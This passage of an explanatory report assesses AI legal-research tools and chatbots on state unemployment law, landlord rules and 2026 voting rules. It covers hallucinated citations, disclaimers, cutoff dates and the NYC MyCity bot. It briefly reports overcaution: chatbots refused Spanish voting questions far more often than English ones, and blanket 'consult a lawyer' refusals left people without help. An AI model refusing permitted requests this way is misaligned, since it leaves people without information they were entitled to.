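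Next, the program attaches the text needed to understand each piece. One item in the US Code begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and is not a full sentence. An ordinary retrieval system returned it with the paragraphs on either side, which did not explain it. STARA added the headings above it, the definition of "the Corporation" (in this chapter, a federal agency that finances development abroad), and the opening words of the list, which require the president to send Congress a reorganisation plan within 120 days of 5 October 2018. With those opening words, a model can identify the item as part of a duty with a deadline in early 2019.

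The user then describes what counts as a match, and a language model turns the description into detailed instructions. An optional keyword filter removes clearly irrelevant provisions. A model reads each remaining provision with its attached text, labels it relevant or not, and gives a reason and a citation. The first tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, for this step.

Surani and colleagues measured how much the added text helps by having the system list federal crimes. With the raw text alone, only 58% of the provisions it flagged were crimes. Better instructions raised this to 76%, and the full context raised it to 98%. The share of crimes for which the system correctly gave the offence, its seriousness and the penalty rose from 28% to 76%, mostly when the researchers added the words that introduce and follow a list. They checked only 50 provisions for each version,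 but the gains are too large to be chance. This comparison is better evidence for the method than STARA's lead over Westlaw and Lexis, because those products may differ from STARA in many undisclosed ways.

The same paper tested Westlaw's survey tool on the list of crimes. The tool found 7% of the crimes in an earlier list by outside researchers, while STARA found 99.8%. Stanford RegLab, which built STARA, reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Westlaw's tool also invented 121 provisions, more than half of everything it returned. General research agents from Google and OpenAI invented far less, but Google's found only 14% of the known crimes and OpenAI's only 4%. Such agents summarise a limited number of sources, which suits a question with one answer much better than a search for 1,500 provisions.

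STARA is too slow to answer a fifty-state question in a chat. It takes about 3.3 hours per question, or 50 minutes if it runs four searches at once. But most users need the law of only one state, which would take about four minutes at the slower rate. An assistant that first asks where the user works can therefore search much more thoroughly. A company could also run surveys in advance and store the results, but it would have to repeat them whenever a state changed its law.

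### Old rules, missing regulations and the wrong state

Afane and colleagues asked how each state calculates weekly benefits. For Michigan, STARA answered that the state pays 67% of a worker's average after-tax weekly wage, but that rule covers only benefit years that began before 1 October 2000. For Indiana, it found a method that applies only to claims from before July 2012. Both states still print these old rules in their codes.

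STARA had detected the dates. Its explanation for Michigan quoted the cut-off, and its explanation for Indiana said that the state "historically used" the method. But the question did not specify whether an expired rule should count, and STARA had to answer "yes" or "no". This caused many of the 44 answers that the researchers classed as reasoning errors. A worker might have noticed the date by reading the whole explanation, but not from the "yes" alone.

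Date-filtered retrieval would not prevent this error, because the current version of Michigan's section still contains the old rule. Vermont's section on extended benefits, which are extra weeks of payment, contains two tests, one for benefit years that began between January 1988 and early March 1993 and one for those that began later. A system has to read such dates in the text and compare them with the date of the claim.

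STARA also missed rules that were not in the statutes. Some states require unemployed people to look for full-time work, while others accept a search for part-time work. Utah, Oregon and Nevada allow a part-time search through regulations or agency policy. The Department's lawyers had included such sources, but STARA searched only statutes, so it found nothing. It could correctly have answered that the statute contains no such rule, but a plain "no" is wrong if a parent in Oregon who can work only mornings asks whether they may look for part-time work.

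The keyword filter caused other misses. About a third of the rules STARA failed to find concerned part-time work or the coverage of small non-profit employers, where states' wording varies a lot. If a state's wording didn't match the filter's keywords, the provision never reached the model.

On two of 1,647 questions, STARA cited a provision from another state. A reader could easily miss this error because states' unemployment laws often use similar wording. People can make the same mistake. The caption of one illustration in the paper refers to a Colorado statute, but the text shown appears to be from Connecticut's code.

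Westlaw AI more often cited law from the right state but on the wrong subject. The researchers asked whether states can deduct debts owed to SNAP, the federal food aid programme, from unemployment payments. For Alaska, it answered "yes" and cited four provisions, which covered child support, agreements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and the food programme's own methods of collecting debts. Four official citations look more convincing than one, and someone checking the answer would have to read them all to find that none allows the deduction.

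In another answer, Westlaw AI said that employers in Tennessee can make voluntary payments to lower their tax rate, with a 120-day deadline and no refunds. The section it cited contains none of this. An employer who relied on the answer could plan a payment that the cited law does not provide for.

Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. They asked three questions for eight states each, first in a survey of all fifty and then again with at most three states at a time. Half of the 24 answers changed, including seven of the eight on whether unemployment insurance excludes members of the National Guard. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, so eight changes corrected an error and four introduced one.

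Narrowing the search probably helped because the tool had less to cover, but three questions are too few to show how much it helps in general. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times, and seven of those answers were wrong. A company that tested only for consistency would therefore have preferred Westlaw AI despite its errors.

### Omissions in the official comparison

STARA answered "yes" 181 times when the Department's comparison said "no". Afane and colleagues read the statutes in each case and concluded that STARA was right in 135 of them. Correcting the official answers raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

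The largest group of omissions concerned overpayments. For California, the Department listed financial hardship as the only ground for letting someone keep money paid by mistake. The state's statute also allows a waiver if the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or if an employer induced the overpayment. An assistant that relied on the federal table, a respectable source, could tell a Californian to pay back money the state might have let them keep.

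Michigan had nine omissions among 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none. The researchers suggest that omissions occur because states use different words for the same idea, put rules in definitions or cross-references, and have codes so long that even careful lawyers miss things. The comparison also gives no citations, which makes its mistakes harder for readers to find.

Other surveys by people have similar gaps. Surani and colleagues had two San Francisco employees search part of the city's code for commissions and other public bodies. In about two hours, one found 21 of the 35 known bodies and the other found 30. STARA found all 111 bodies on the city's list that met the definition, and 33 more. A test that treats a list compiled by people as the truth will therefore mark some correct answers wrong, as happened with STARA.

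The 92% figure is less reliable than the 83% because most of the researchers belong to the Stanford group that built STARA, and they decided which disputed answers were right. They published their reasons for many of these decisions, some of which are open to argument. For example, they counted the Department as having missed Missouri's section on an "alternate base period", which lets people qualify for benefits on more recent wages. But they noted that parts of the section depend on a federal act of 2009, and the Department's lawyers may have left it out because that condition was not met. The researchers also counted California and Washington as having self-employment assistance because their statutes authorise it, although they found no active programme in either state that an unemployed person wanting to start a business could join.

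The researchers also did not recheck the answers on which STARA and the Department agreed. If both missed a rule, their wrong "no" still counts as correct.

The fair comparison is between STARA's uncorrected 83% and the commercial tools' 64% and 58%, because the researchers corrected only STARA's score, to 92%, for the Department's omissions. STARA's lead on the uncorrected scores is large enough to remain even if many individual states' answers were disputed. The researchers checked the commercial tools' apparent false alarms on only a few types of question. On three of these, five of Westlaw AI's 47 turned out to be correct, as did three of Lexis+ AI's eight and seven of STARA's nine. On two others, about how benefits are calculated and about voluntary tax payments, six of Westlaw AI's 37 were correct and two of Lexis+ AI's five. A full correction would probably raise Westlaw AI's score,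 since it answers "yes" so often. It could lower Lexis+ AI's, because answers that matched a wrong official "no" would now count as errors.

### Earlier and newer tests of legal products

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers advertised research tools that avoided "hallucinations", or false statements by a language model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4's rate without any documents was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

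Seventy of the questions had answers that depended on place or time. Some asked about points on which federal appeals courts disagree, and others about one court's local rules or a recent change in the law. The tools hallucinated slightly more often on these questions than on the rest, but the difference was too small for place and time to be the main problem. The tools also made many mistakes on general questions, such as those from bar exams.

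In 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, the tool had relied on a source that did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong court or a later decision had overruled it. The share was 34% for Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and 23% for Westlaw's tool, which more often had suitable documents but misread them.

One of Practical Law's errors shows how quickly a correct answer can change. Researchers asked the tool whether the law can stop people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas. The tool said yes, although according to its own source, the region's appeals court had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under these orders. The researchers rightly marked the answer wrong in the spring, but it became a fair statement of the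 law in June 2024, when the US Supreme Court upheld the ban.

Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool wrote its answer, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag in the KeyCite citator. If so, users saw the bad rule without the flag that would have warned them. A safer design would also remove the claim, or show the flagged case beside it.

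LexisNexis disputed the results. Its chief product officer told Legal Dive that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate, and that users can check each source through its linked citation. The company had also released a new version of its tool by then. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so their rates do not measure how often the tools failed in everyday use. The tools they tested are also now more than two years old.

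More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that specialised legal products trailed ChatGPT on a task covering all fifty states. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a federal appeals court found errors in April 2026 in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, apparently after August 2025. A single brief doesn't show how often such errors occur.

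No one appears to have published LaborBench results for the strongest models of late 2026. They would probably beat the small models in Hariri and Ho's test by a wide margin, since newer models read long legal texts much better. But a better model cannot find an Oregon regulation in a collection that contains only statutes, and it still has to guess whether a vague question covers expired rules.

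### Wording the question and reporting the answer

Afane and colleagues recommend that a survey question specify the period it covers and whether expired rules count. For Michigan, a system could ask: "Under the statutes and regulations in force on 5 December 2026, does the state base weekly benefits for new claims on the worker's average weekly wage? Answer no if the rule covers only earlier claims." That wording should prevent the error with the pre-October 2000 rule. The assistant can write the question once it knows the state and the date of the claim, so the user never has to see it.

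The question should also define terms that sound alike. Several states have an "extended base period" for people who couldn't work because of an injury. Westlaw AI often confused this with the alternative base period, which is open to anyone whose earlier wages were too low. It reported that 49 states have an alternative base period, while the Department had counted 38. A sentence explaining the difference would fit even within Westlaw's 300-character limit.

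The assistant should then report which kinds of source it searched. If it says "I found no such rule in Oregon's statutes, but I did not search its regulations", the parent who can work only mornings knows to check the regulations next. A plain "no" leaves out that the search was incomplete. In its fifty-state surveys, Lexis+ AI listed only the states where it had found a rule, so the researchers had to count every other state as a "no". A reader of such a list cannot tell whether a missing state has no rule or the tool failed to find it.

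For each state, the answer should quote the provision it relies on and link to it. Afane and colleagues could find the 135 omissions because STARA had cited a section every time it said "yes". The four irrelevant citations for Alaska show that a citation alone is not enough. With the provision's text, a reader can see within a minute whether it concerns the right subject. In the survey on food aid debts, Lexis+ AI got credit under yes-or-no scoring for naming New Hampshire, although the passage it gave was about a self-employment programme and noted that the statute did not mention such debts. A New Hampshire resident could not have learned from that passage whether the state can reduce their payments.

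An answer about Vermont's extended benefits could combine these points: "No. Vermont required total wages of 1.5 times the best quarter only for benefit years that began between 3 January 1988 and 6 March 1993. See section 1423(a)(3) and (4). I searched the state's statutes, not its regulations." A claims officer could quickly check this against the section. A system needs the full section to produce this answer, because the second of the cited paragraphs shows which test replaced the one in the first.

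## Do dates and warnings in an answer protect the reader?

A warning doesn't change the answer above it, so it protects only readers who notice it and act on it. In experiments, general warnings have had small or mixed effects, and links to sources have helped a little more. None of the main experiments used questions about current local law.

### The same answer in five forms

Suppose a tenant asks in December 2026, "Can my landlord in Wales evict me without giving a reason?" The correct answer is yes, usually with six months' notice. An assistant can add different warnings to that answer, or withhold it.

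| Form | Wording | What the tenant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "Yes, usually with six months' notice. AI can make mistakes, and this is not legal advice." | Look for the law without knowing where to start |
| Knowledge cutoff | "Yes, usually with six months' notice. My training data ends in December 2025." | Search for later changes, after working out which law to search for |
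| Dated caveat | "Yes, usually with six months' notice. This applies in Wales. I checked sections 173 and 174 of the Renting Homes (Wales) Act 2016 on legislation.gov.uk on 5 December 2026." | Open the two sections and compare them with the answer |
| Notice of a pending change | "Yes, usually with six months' notice. The Welsh Government plans to restrict these evictions but has not yet changed the law." | Ask again if a notice arrives next year |
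| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about eviction. Please ask a housing adviser." | Find an adviser, or try another chatbot |

The wording matters most when the answer is wrong. If the assistant gave the English rule instead, a caveat that named England would help the tenant see the mistake, but the blanket disclaimer and the cutoff would not, because they could accompany any answer.

A notice of a pending change serves a different purpose from a dated caveat, so an assistant can use both. But a hurried reader may mistake the planned change for current law, and the notice goes out of date once the Welsh Parliament acts.

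### Do people act on general warnings?

The best result for a disclaimer comes from a test of reasoning. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer, another saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, and another got advice that did not give the answer directly.

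These changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but they also tended to make people follow good advice less often. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions.

Logic questions are a favourable test of a warning, because a reader who takes it seriously can work through the reasoning again. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out facts that people either know or don't. A notice period is such a fact, since a tenant in Cardiff can't reason out whether it is two months or six. The researchers also chose questions that a search engine could not answer, so the experiment could not show whether a disclaimer makes people look things up.

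In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had a small disclaimer, some a bold one, some a banner at the top and some none. People rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement made no statistically significant difference. The 3.12 was for texts with no disclaimer, so these ratings are a poor measure of influence. One respondent took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was aware of its limits, and trusted the information more. The survey is too small to show how common that reaction is.

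Readers may also stop noticing a line that appears under every answer, as Todkar suggests, but a survey that takes less than ten minutes can't show the effect of a year of daily use. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), most respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on legal matters. Regular users, who have presumably seen the most warnings, trusted them more than others did. This doesn't prove that warnings lose their effect, because people who trust the tools probably use them more.

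In medicine, models have largely stopped adding such warnings. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from different years and counted answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional. The share fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, and they used the developer interface, which leaves out the fixed notices in chat apps. They recommend disclaimers that vary with the seriousness of the question. Such disclaimers would probably also be harder to ignore than the same sentence every time.

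### Links, explanations and confidence scores

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of links to sources in an AI's answers. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The links led to real, relevant pages.

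| What came with the AI's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong | Their confidence when it was wrong, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Adding only sources to wrong answers cut agreement with them by ten percentage points, but more than two thirds of people still agreed. Chatbots usually give an explanation as well as sources. When wrong answers came with both, people accepted them almost as often as bare wrong answers and felt more confident about the result.

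The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answers often matched what people already believed. This probably made people agree with wrong answers more often. A tenant who has always heard that landlords need a reason to evict might also be more inclined to accept the English rule when an assistant repeats it.

People opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. Citations can raise trust even among people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. For some, the researchers replaced the links with ones from other people's questions. Citations increased trust even when the links were random, and people who checked the links trusted the answers less.

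Showing readers a model's uncertainty scores has had mixed effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Participants could also search the web or open links. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of the reasoning or a colour behind each word, and a control group saw none.

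Colouring the words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring each step made them check outside sources less. No version reliably improved people's accuracy. A legal assistant that scored each sentence of its answer might therefore discourage people from checking the statute.

The largest experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), measured first impressions. It showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer carried a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, some combination of these, or nothing. People rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave five times the usual starting dose. The choice of label had only a tiny effect. People could not click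 on the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment does not show whether the icons would have led them to check.

These results may not carry over to law. The closest any of the studies came to local law was a sample question about whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. It came from the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people used ChatGPT. People with a real legal problem have more at stake than paid participants and may check more carefully. In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans by Warren and colleagues, 39% gave high stakes as a reason for checking an AI's answer.

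Accounts of real disputes are less encouraging. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, read 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% described checking the output independently, for example against another model, an official source or a lawyer. The true share is probably higher, because some people may have checked without mentioning it. In 30 of the threads, people asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's output before they acted.

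### When the date is wrong

A cutoff notice is useful only if the date is right, and models often misstate their own cutoff dates. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 and looked for the dates at which the models' accuracy fell sharply.

| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Sharp falls in accuracy |
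|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024 and June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may state their cutoff dates more accurately. But no single date could describe Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge, which became patchy almost two years before its official cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) gives the example of someone who uses a model for tax advice because its advertised cutoff is 2023, although the tax code it learned dates from 2022. A model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated date, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

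A correct training cutoff date can lead readers to check whether an answer is outdated and miss that it follows another country's rules. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The model relied on higher American limits and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024. The researchers treat this as outdated knowledge and estimate that the model's training data ended in October 2023. A worker in Poland would also have needed to know that the answer used American standards, which a cutoff date does not reveal.

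The date in a caveat about a source can be wrong. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) warns that a system relying on publication dates will treat republished old content as current. Extra dates can also confuse the model. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), researchers gave models two conflicting versions of a text. Changing only the recorded collection dates changed the models' answers, even though the revision dates stayed the same.

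A model can also write "I checked this today" without having opened the page. A developer can prevent this by having ordinary software insert the link and the date from the search log, and leave out the caveat if no search took place. The software should also add the source's own "up to date as of" date.

A precise date, such as "checked on 5 December 2026", may persuade readers that someone has already done the checking for them, though no experiment appears to have tested this. High confidence ratings had this effect on one of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed. She assumed that the AI had verified its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

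### Why a specific caveat can still help

The main argument for a dated caveat is that it makes the answer easier to check, because a link to the right section saves the tenant from searching for it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 45 people wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it conflicted with the linked sources.

Quoting the provision makes the answer even easier to check. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people engage more with sources when the text opens inside the chat than when they have to follow a link.

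A caveat also has to be noticed to protect the reader. If an assistant adds one even when explaining what a lease is, readers learn to skip caveats, including the one on a filing deadline. It would make more sense to reserve them for rules that differ between places or have changed recently.

Dates and warnings don't protect readers from a wrong answer if they don't check it. Based on the figures from Kim and colleagues, these readers could easily be the majority.

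### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, promising "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY asked it about city rules. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the bot told them that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Taking tips and refusing cash are illegal, and turning away tenants with vouchers is illegal except in rare circumstances.

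The page for New York City’s chatbot already carried a note that the bot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported that the city was still keeping the bot online days after the reporters published their findings. The city did strengthen the warning, telling users to double-check answers through the links provided and not to use them as "legal or professional advice".

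The wrong answers continued. When the reporters asked whether they could use the bot for professional business advice, it answered yes. Evidently, either the bot had not been given the text of its own disclaimer or the text did not affect its answer.

Nobody appears to have measured how many businesses followed the bot's advice, so it is unclear how many people the warnings protected. But the case shows that a general warning does little to help even a careful reader, because a shop owner who asked about refusing cash had no more reason to doubt that answer than any of the bot's correct ones. The links would have helped only if one led to the city's 2020 law on cash payments, which contradicted the answer.

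The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the bot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By January 2026, users also had to accept the bot's limitations before using it. That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down.

At a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, Mamdani presented the closure as a way to save money and said the bot had cost about half a million dollars. The $100 million figure in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* covers the whole MyCity system of online services. A member of the mayor's transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested the bot as a possible cut. The bot had stayed online for almost two years after the reporters first exposed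 its errors.

### When should an assistant refuse?

A refusal prevents the harm of a wrong answer but also loses the benefit of a right one. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss to someone who follows a wrong answer, and d the share of readers who catch the error because of a warning. Let B be the value of a right answer compared with no answer. Refusing is better than answering with a warning when

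q × (1 − d) × L > (1 − q) × B

In the earlier example, a tenant would lose £2,000 by missing the deadline to defend an eviction claim. Suppose a warning leads one reader in ten to catch a wrong date. If the tenant can phone a free adviser the same day, a right answer from the assistant might save them £100 worth of time and worry. The assistant should then give the adviser's phone number instead of answering if its answer has more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. If the tenant has nobody else to ask, a right answer might be worth £1,000, and the threshold rises to about 36%.

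Many people cannot get the legal help they need. Owens and colleagues describe how a 2012 Act removed or limited legal aid in England and Wales for many housing, benefits and family cases. The number of legal aid offices then fell substantially, leaving some areas with none. They also cite a finding that low-income people in the United States get no help or not enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For these people, "please consult a lawyer" may be no more useful than no answer, and they may also turn to a less careful chatbot.

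A model also has to detect when it lacks the information to answer. Pęzik and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if they were unsure. For events after the last fall in each model's accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, gpt-oss-120b 32% and the small model Gemma 3 4B 13%. Those questions were about recent news, and many included a date. A question about a notice period contains no such clue that the rule has changed since the model was trained. Developers should therefore base refusals on whether a search found the current rule for the right place, not on the model's own estimate of its knowledge.

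Refusing makes most sense when the assistant can't find the current rule, a mistake would be hard to undo, and the user can reach a better source in time. Even then, it can withhold only the part it can't confirm. For the tenant with the eviction claim, it could write: "I couldn't confirm the current deadline, so I won't guess. Look for the date on the court papers today, and don't wait for advice before you reply." That gives someone without an adviser a next step and doesn't risk a wrong date.

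## How well did chatbots handle state voting rules in 2026?

Before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, several groups tested how well chatbots explained the voting rules. The share of answers they marked as faulty ranged from zero to almost a third, largely because the groups asked different questions and counted different things as faults. In October, OpenAI added regularly updated election data to ChatGPT, but none of these tests can show whether the data made its answers more accurate.

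Voting rules are a demanding test for an assistant. States set their own deadlines for registering and returning a postal ballot, polling places depend on the voter's address, and legislatures and courts change the rules between elections. A voter who misses a deadline usually can't fix the mistake until the next election.

### No false claims, but few links to official sites

*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, an organisation that gives legal and research support to state officials, covers 899 answers from ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results. In September and October 2025, the researchers asked how to register to vote in six states and when each state's primary and general elections were. They found a false claim in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's.

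In January and February 2026 they asked a longer list of questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, including some about postal voting, polling places and candidates. This time they found no false claims.

That result is less impressive for Google than it looks. Around 2 February, during the test, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with only a list of links, which contains no claims that could be false. All 79 answers the researchers collected through one of their two Google set-ups were lists of this kind.

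The result for ChatGPT is stronger evidence of improvement. The published percentages imply about 160 answers, and a chatbot that still made errors 8% of the time would almost never give that many answers without an error. But the questions and states had changed since the autumn, so ChatGPT may have improved less than the figures suggest.

An answer counted as accurate if everything in it was true, even if it left out something the voter needed. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT's list was incomplete 88.9% of the time. Every written answer about Arizona's race was incomplete. At least nine people had declared there, and others could still file.

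States United also checked whether answers sent voters to the state's official election website, because the office that sets or administers a deadline usually publishes changes there first. ChatGPT mentioned the site in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. When asked for the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the site 88.2% of the time and Google's summaries always did. A chatbot can't answer that question without the voter's address and a map of voting districts, so it has to refer the voter to the state's search tool. The chatbots often left the link out when asked about a registration deadline, which seems answerable without help.

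After Google switched to lists of links, its score for mentioning the official site fell to zero. The drop overstates the change, because a list of links has no text that could recommend a site. Voters could still reach an official page from the lists, which had about ten links and averaged between one and two to state government pages, but nothing indicated which links to trust.

### Recently changed rules in ten states

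A harder test followed in June 2026 in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary, such as "Can I vote by mail in Ohio?", and five contained a false or misleading claim about elections.

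Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers based on official sources. In English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% got the main point right but had an omission that could cause a voter trouble, such as a missing deadline. About 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong for other reasons.

In the Time article *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) mentions a new study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. This is almost certainly the ISD (2026) study, since ISD lists Time among the outlets that interviewed its researchers. The two reports therefore count as one piece of evidence.

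The models differed widely:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the models would probably score better across the whole country. They also asked each question only once per model and language, and a model can answer differently the next time, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

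Several of the worst results came from rules that had changed. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the one on file gets a few days to confirm it. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days after the election, but a temporary law had shortened it to five calendar days for elections up to 2026. For the November election, that made the deadline Sunday 8 November rather than Tuesday 10 November, and a voter who relied on the later date could have lost their vote. The five-business-day deadline could become correct again once the temporary law lapses.

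Pennsylvania voters must date the outer envelope of a postal ballot, but a court ruled in 2025 that officials could not reject a ballot just because the date was missing or wrong. All six models answered in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot for this reason.

The Minnesota error was simpler. Models often gave an outdated rule about who can serve as the witness that postal voters need. Until 2024 the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but now any adult US citizen can do it. A new resident whose friends were all registered elsewhere might have given up or paid a notary unnecessarily.

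The models made a different kind of mistake about Ohio's rules. When asked whether someone who had missed the deadline for changing their address could still vote, they gave outdated or wrong answers seven times out of 12. They often named the wrong polling place, because the right one depends on the voter's circumstances. They also overstated the consequences of voting in the wrong place with a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible.

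De la Fuente and colleagues distinguish between Arizona and Ohio. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right and the gap between the best and the worst was fairly small, which suggests that up-to-date information was hard for any of them to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available and some models used it much better than others. Better data would probably help most in Arizona, and a better model in Ohio.

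The wording of a question also affected whether the models mentioned an important exception. Utah asks people who vote by post to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in ten of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. Voters who don't know about the rule can't ask about it directly, so the broader questions better show what most people would learn.

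All the models could search the web, but they didn't always do so. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. Among answers with citations, the type of source made little difference. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, yet government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. A link to an official page lets the voter check an answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

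### Less complete answers in Spanish

Across the six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Missing details caused about two thirds of that drop. On whether someone can vote by mail, for example, about 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with only 42% of the Spanish ones. The share of outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

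The questions named the state, so the assistant did not have to guess it from the language. Translation caused some of the confusion, for example between a polling place and a county election office. The models rejected 91% of false claims in English and 89% in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models could draw on many news reports and fact-checks about these well-known claims. A rule about who may witness a ballot in Minnesota gets much less coverage.

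### What did the October tests find?

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a larger project by the group Innovating for the Public Good. A research firm collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 closely fought races. The firm took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what voters ask.

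In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The group judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The second figure is a better measure of harm, because a voter may still get to the polls despite an old date in a side remark.

Error rates varied greatly by chatbot, so the overall figure of 13.9% doesn't describe the best or worst products well. About one in three of Claude's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. ChatGPT also did better than Claude in the June test, which makes their ranking here more believable.

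In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish questions about voting in this test also got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A test that scored only the answers given would miss this difference.

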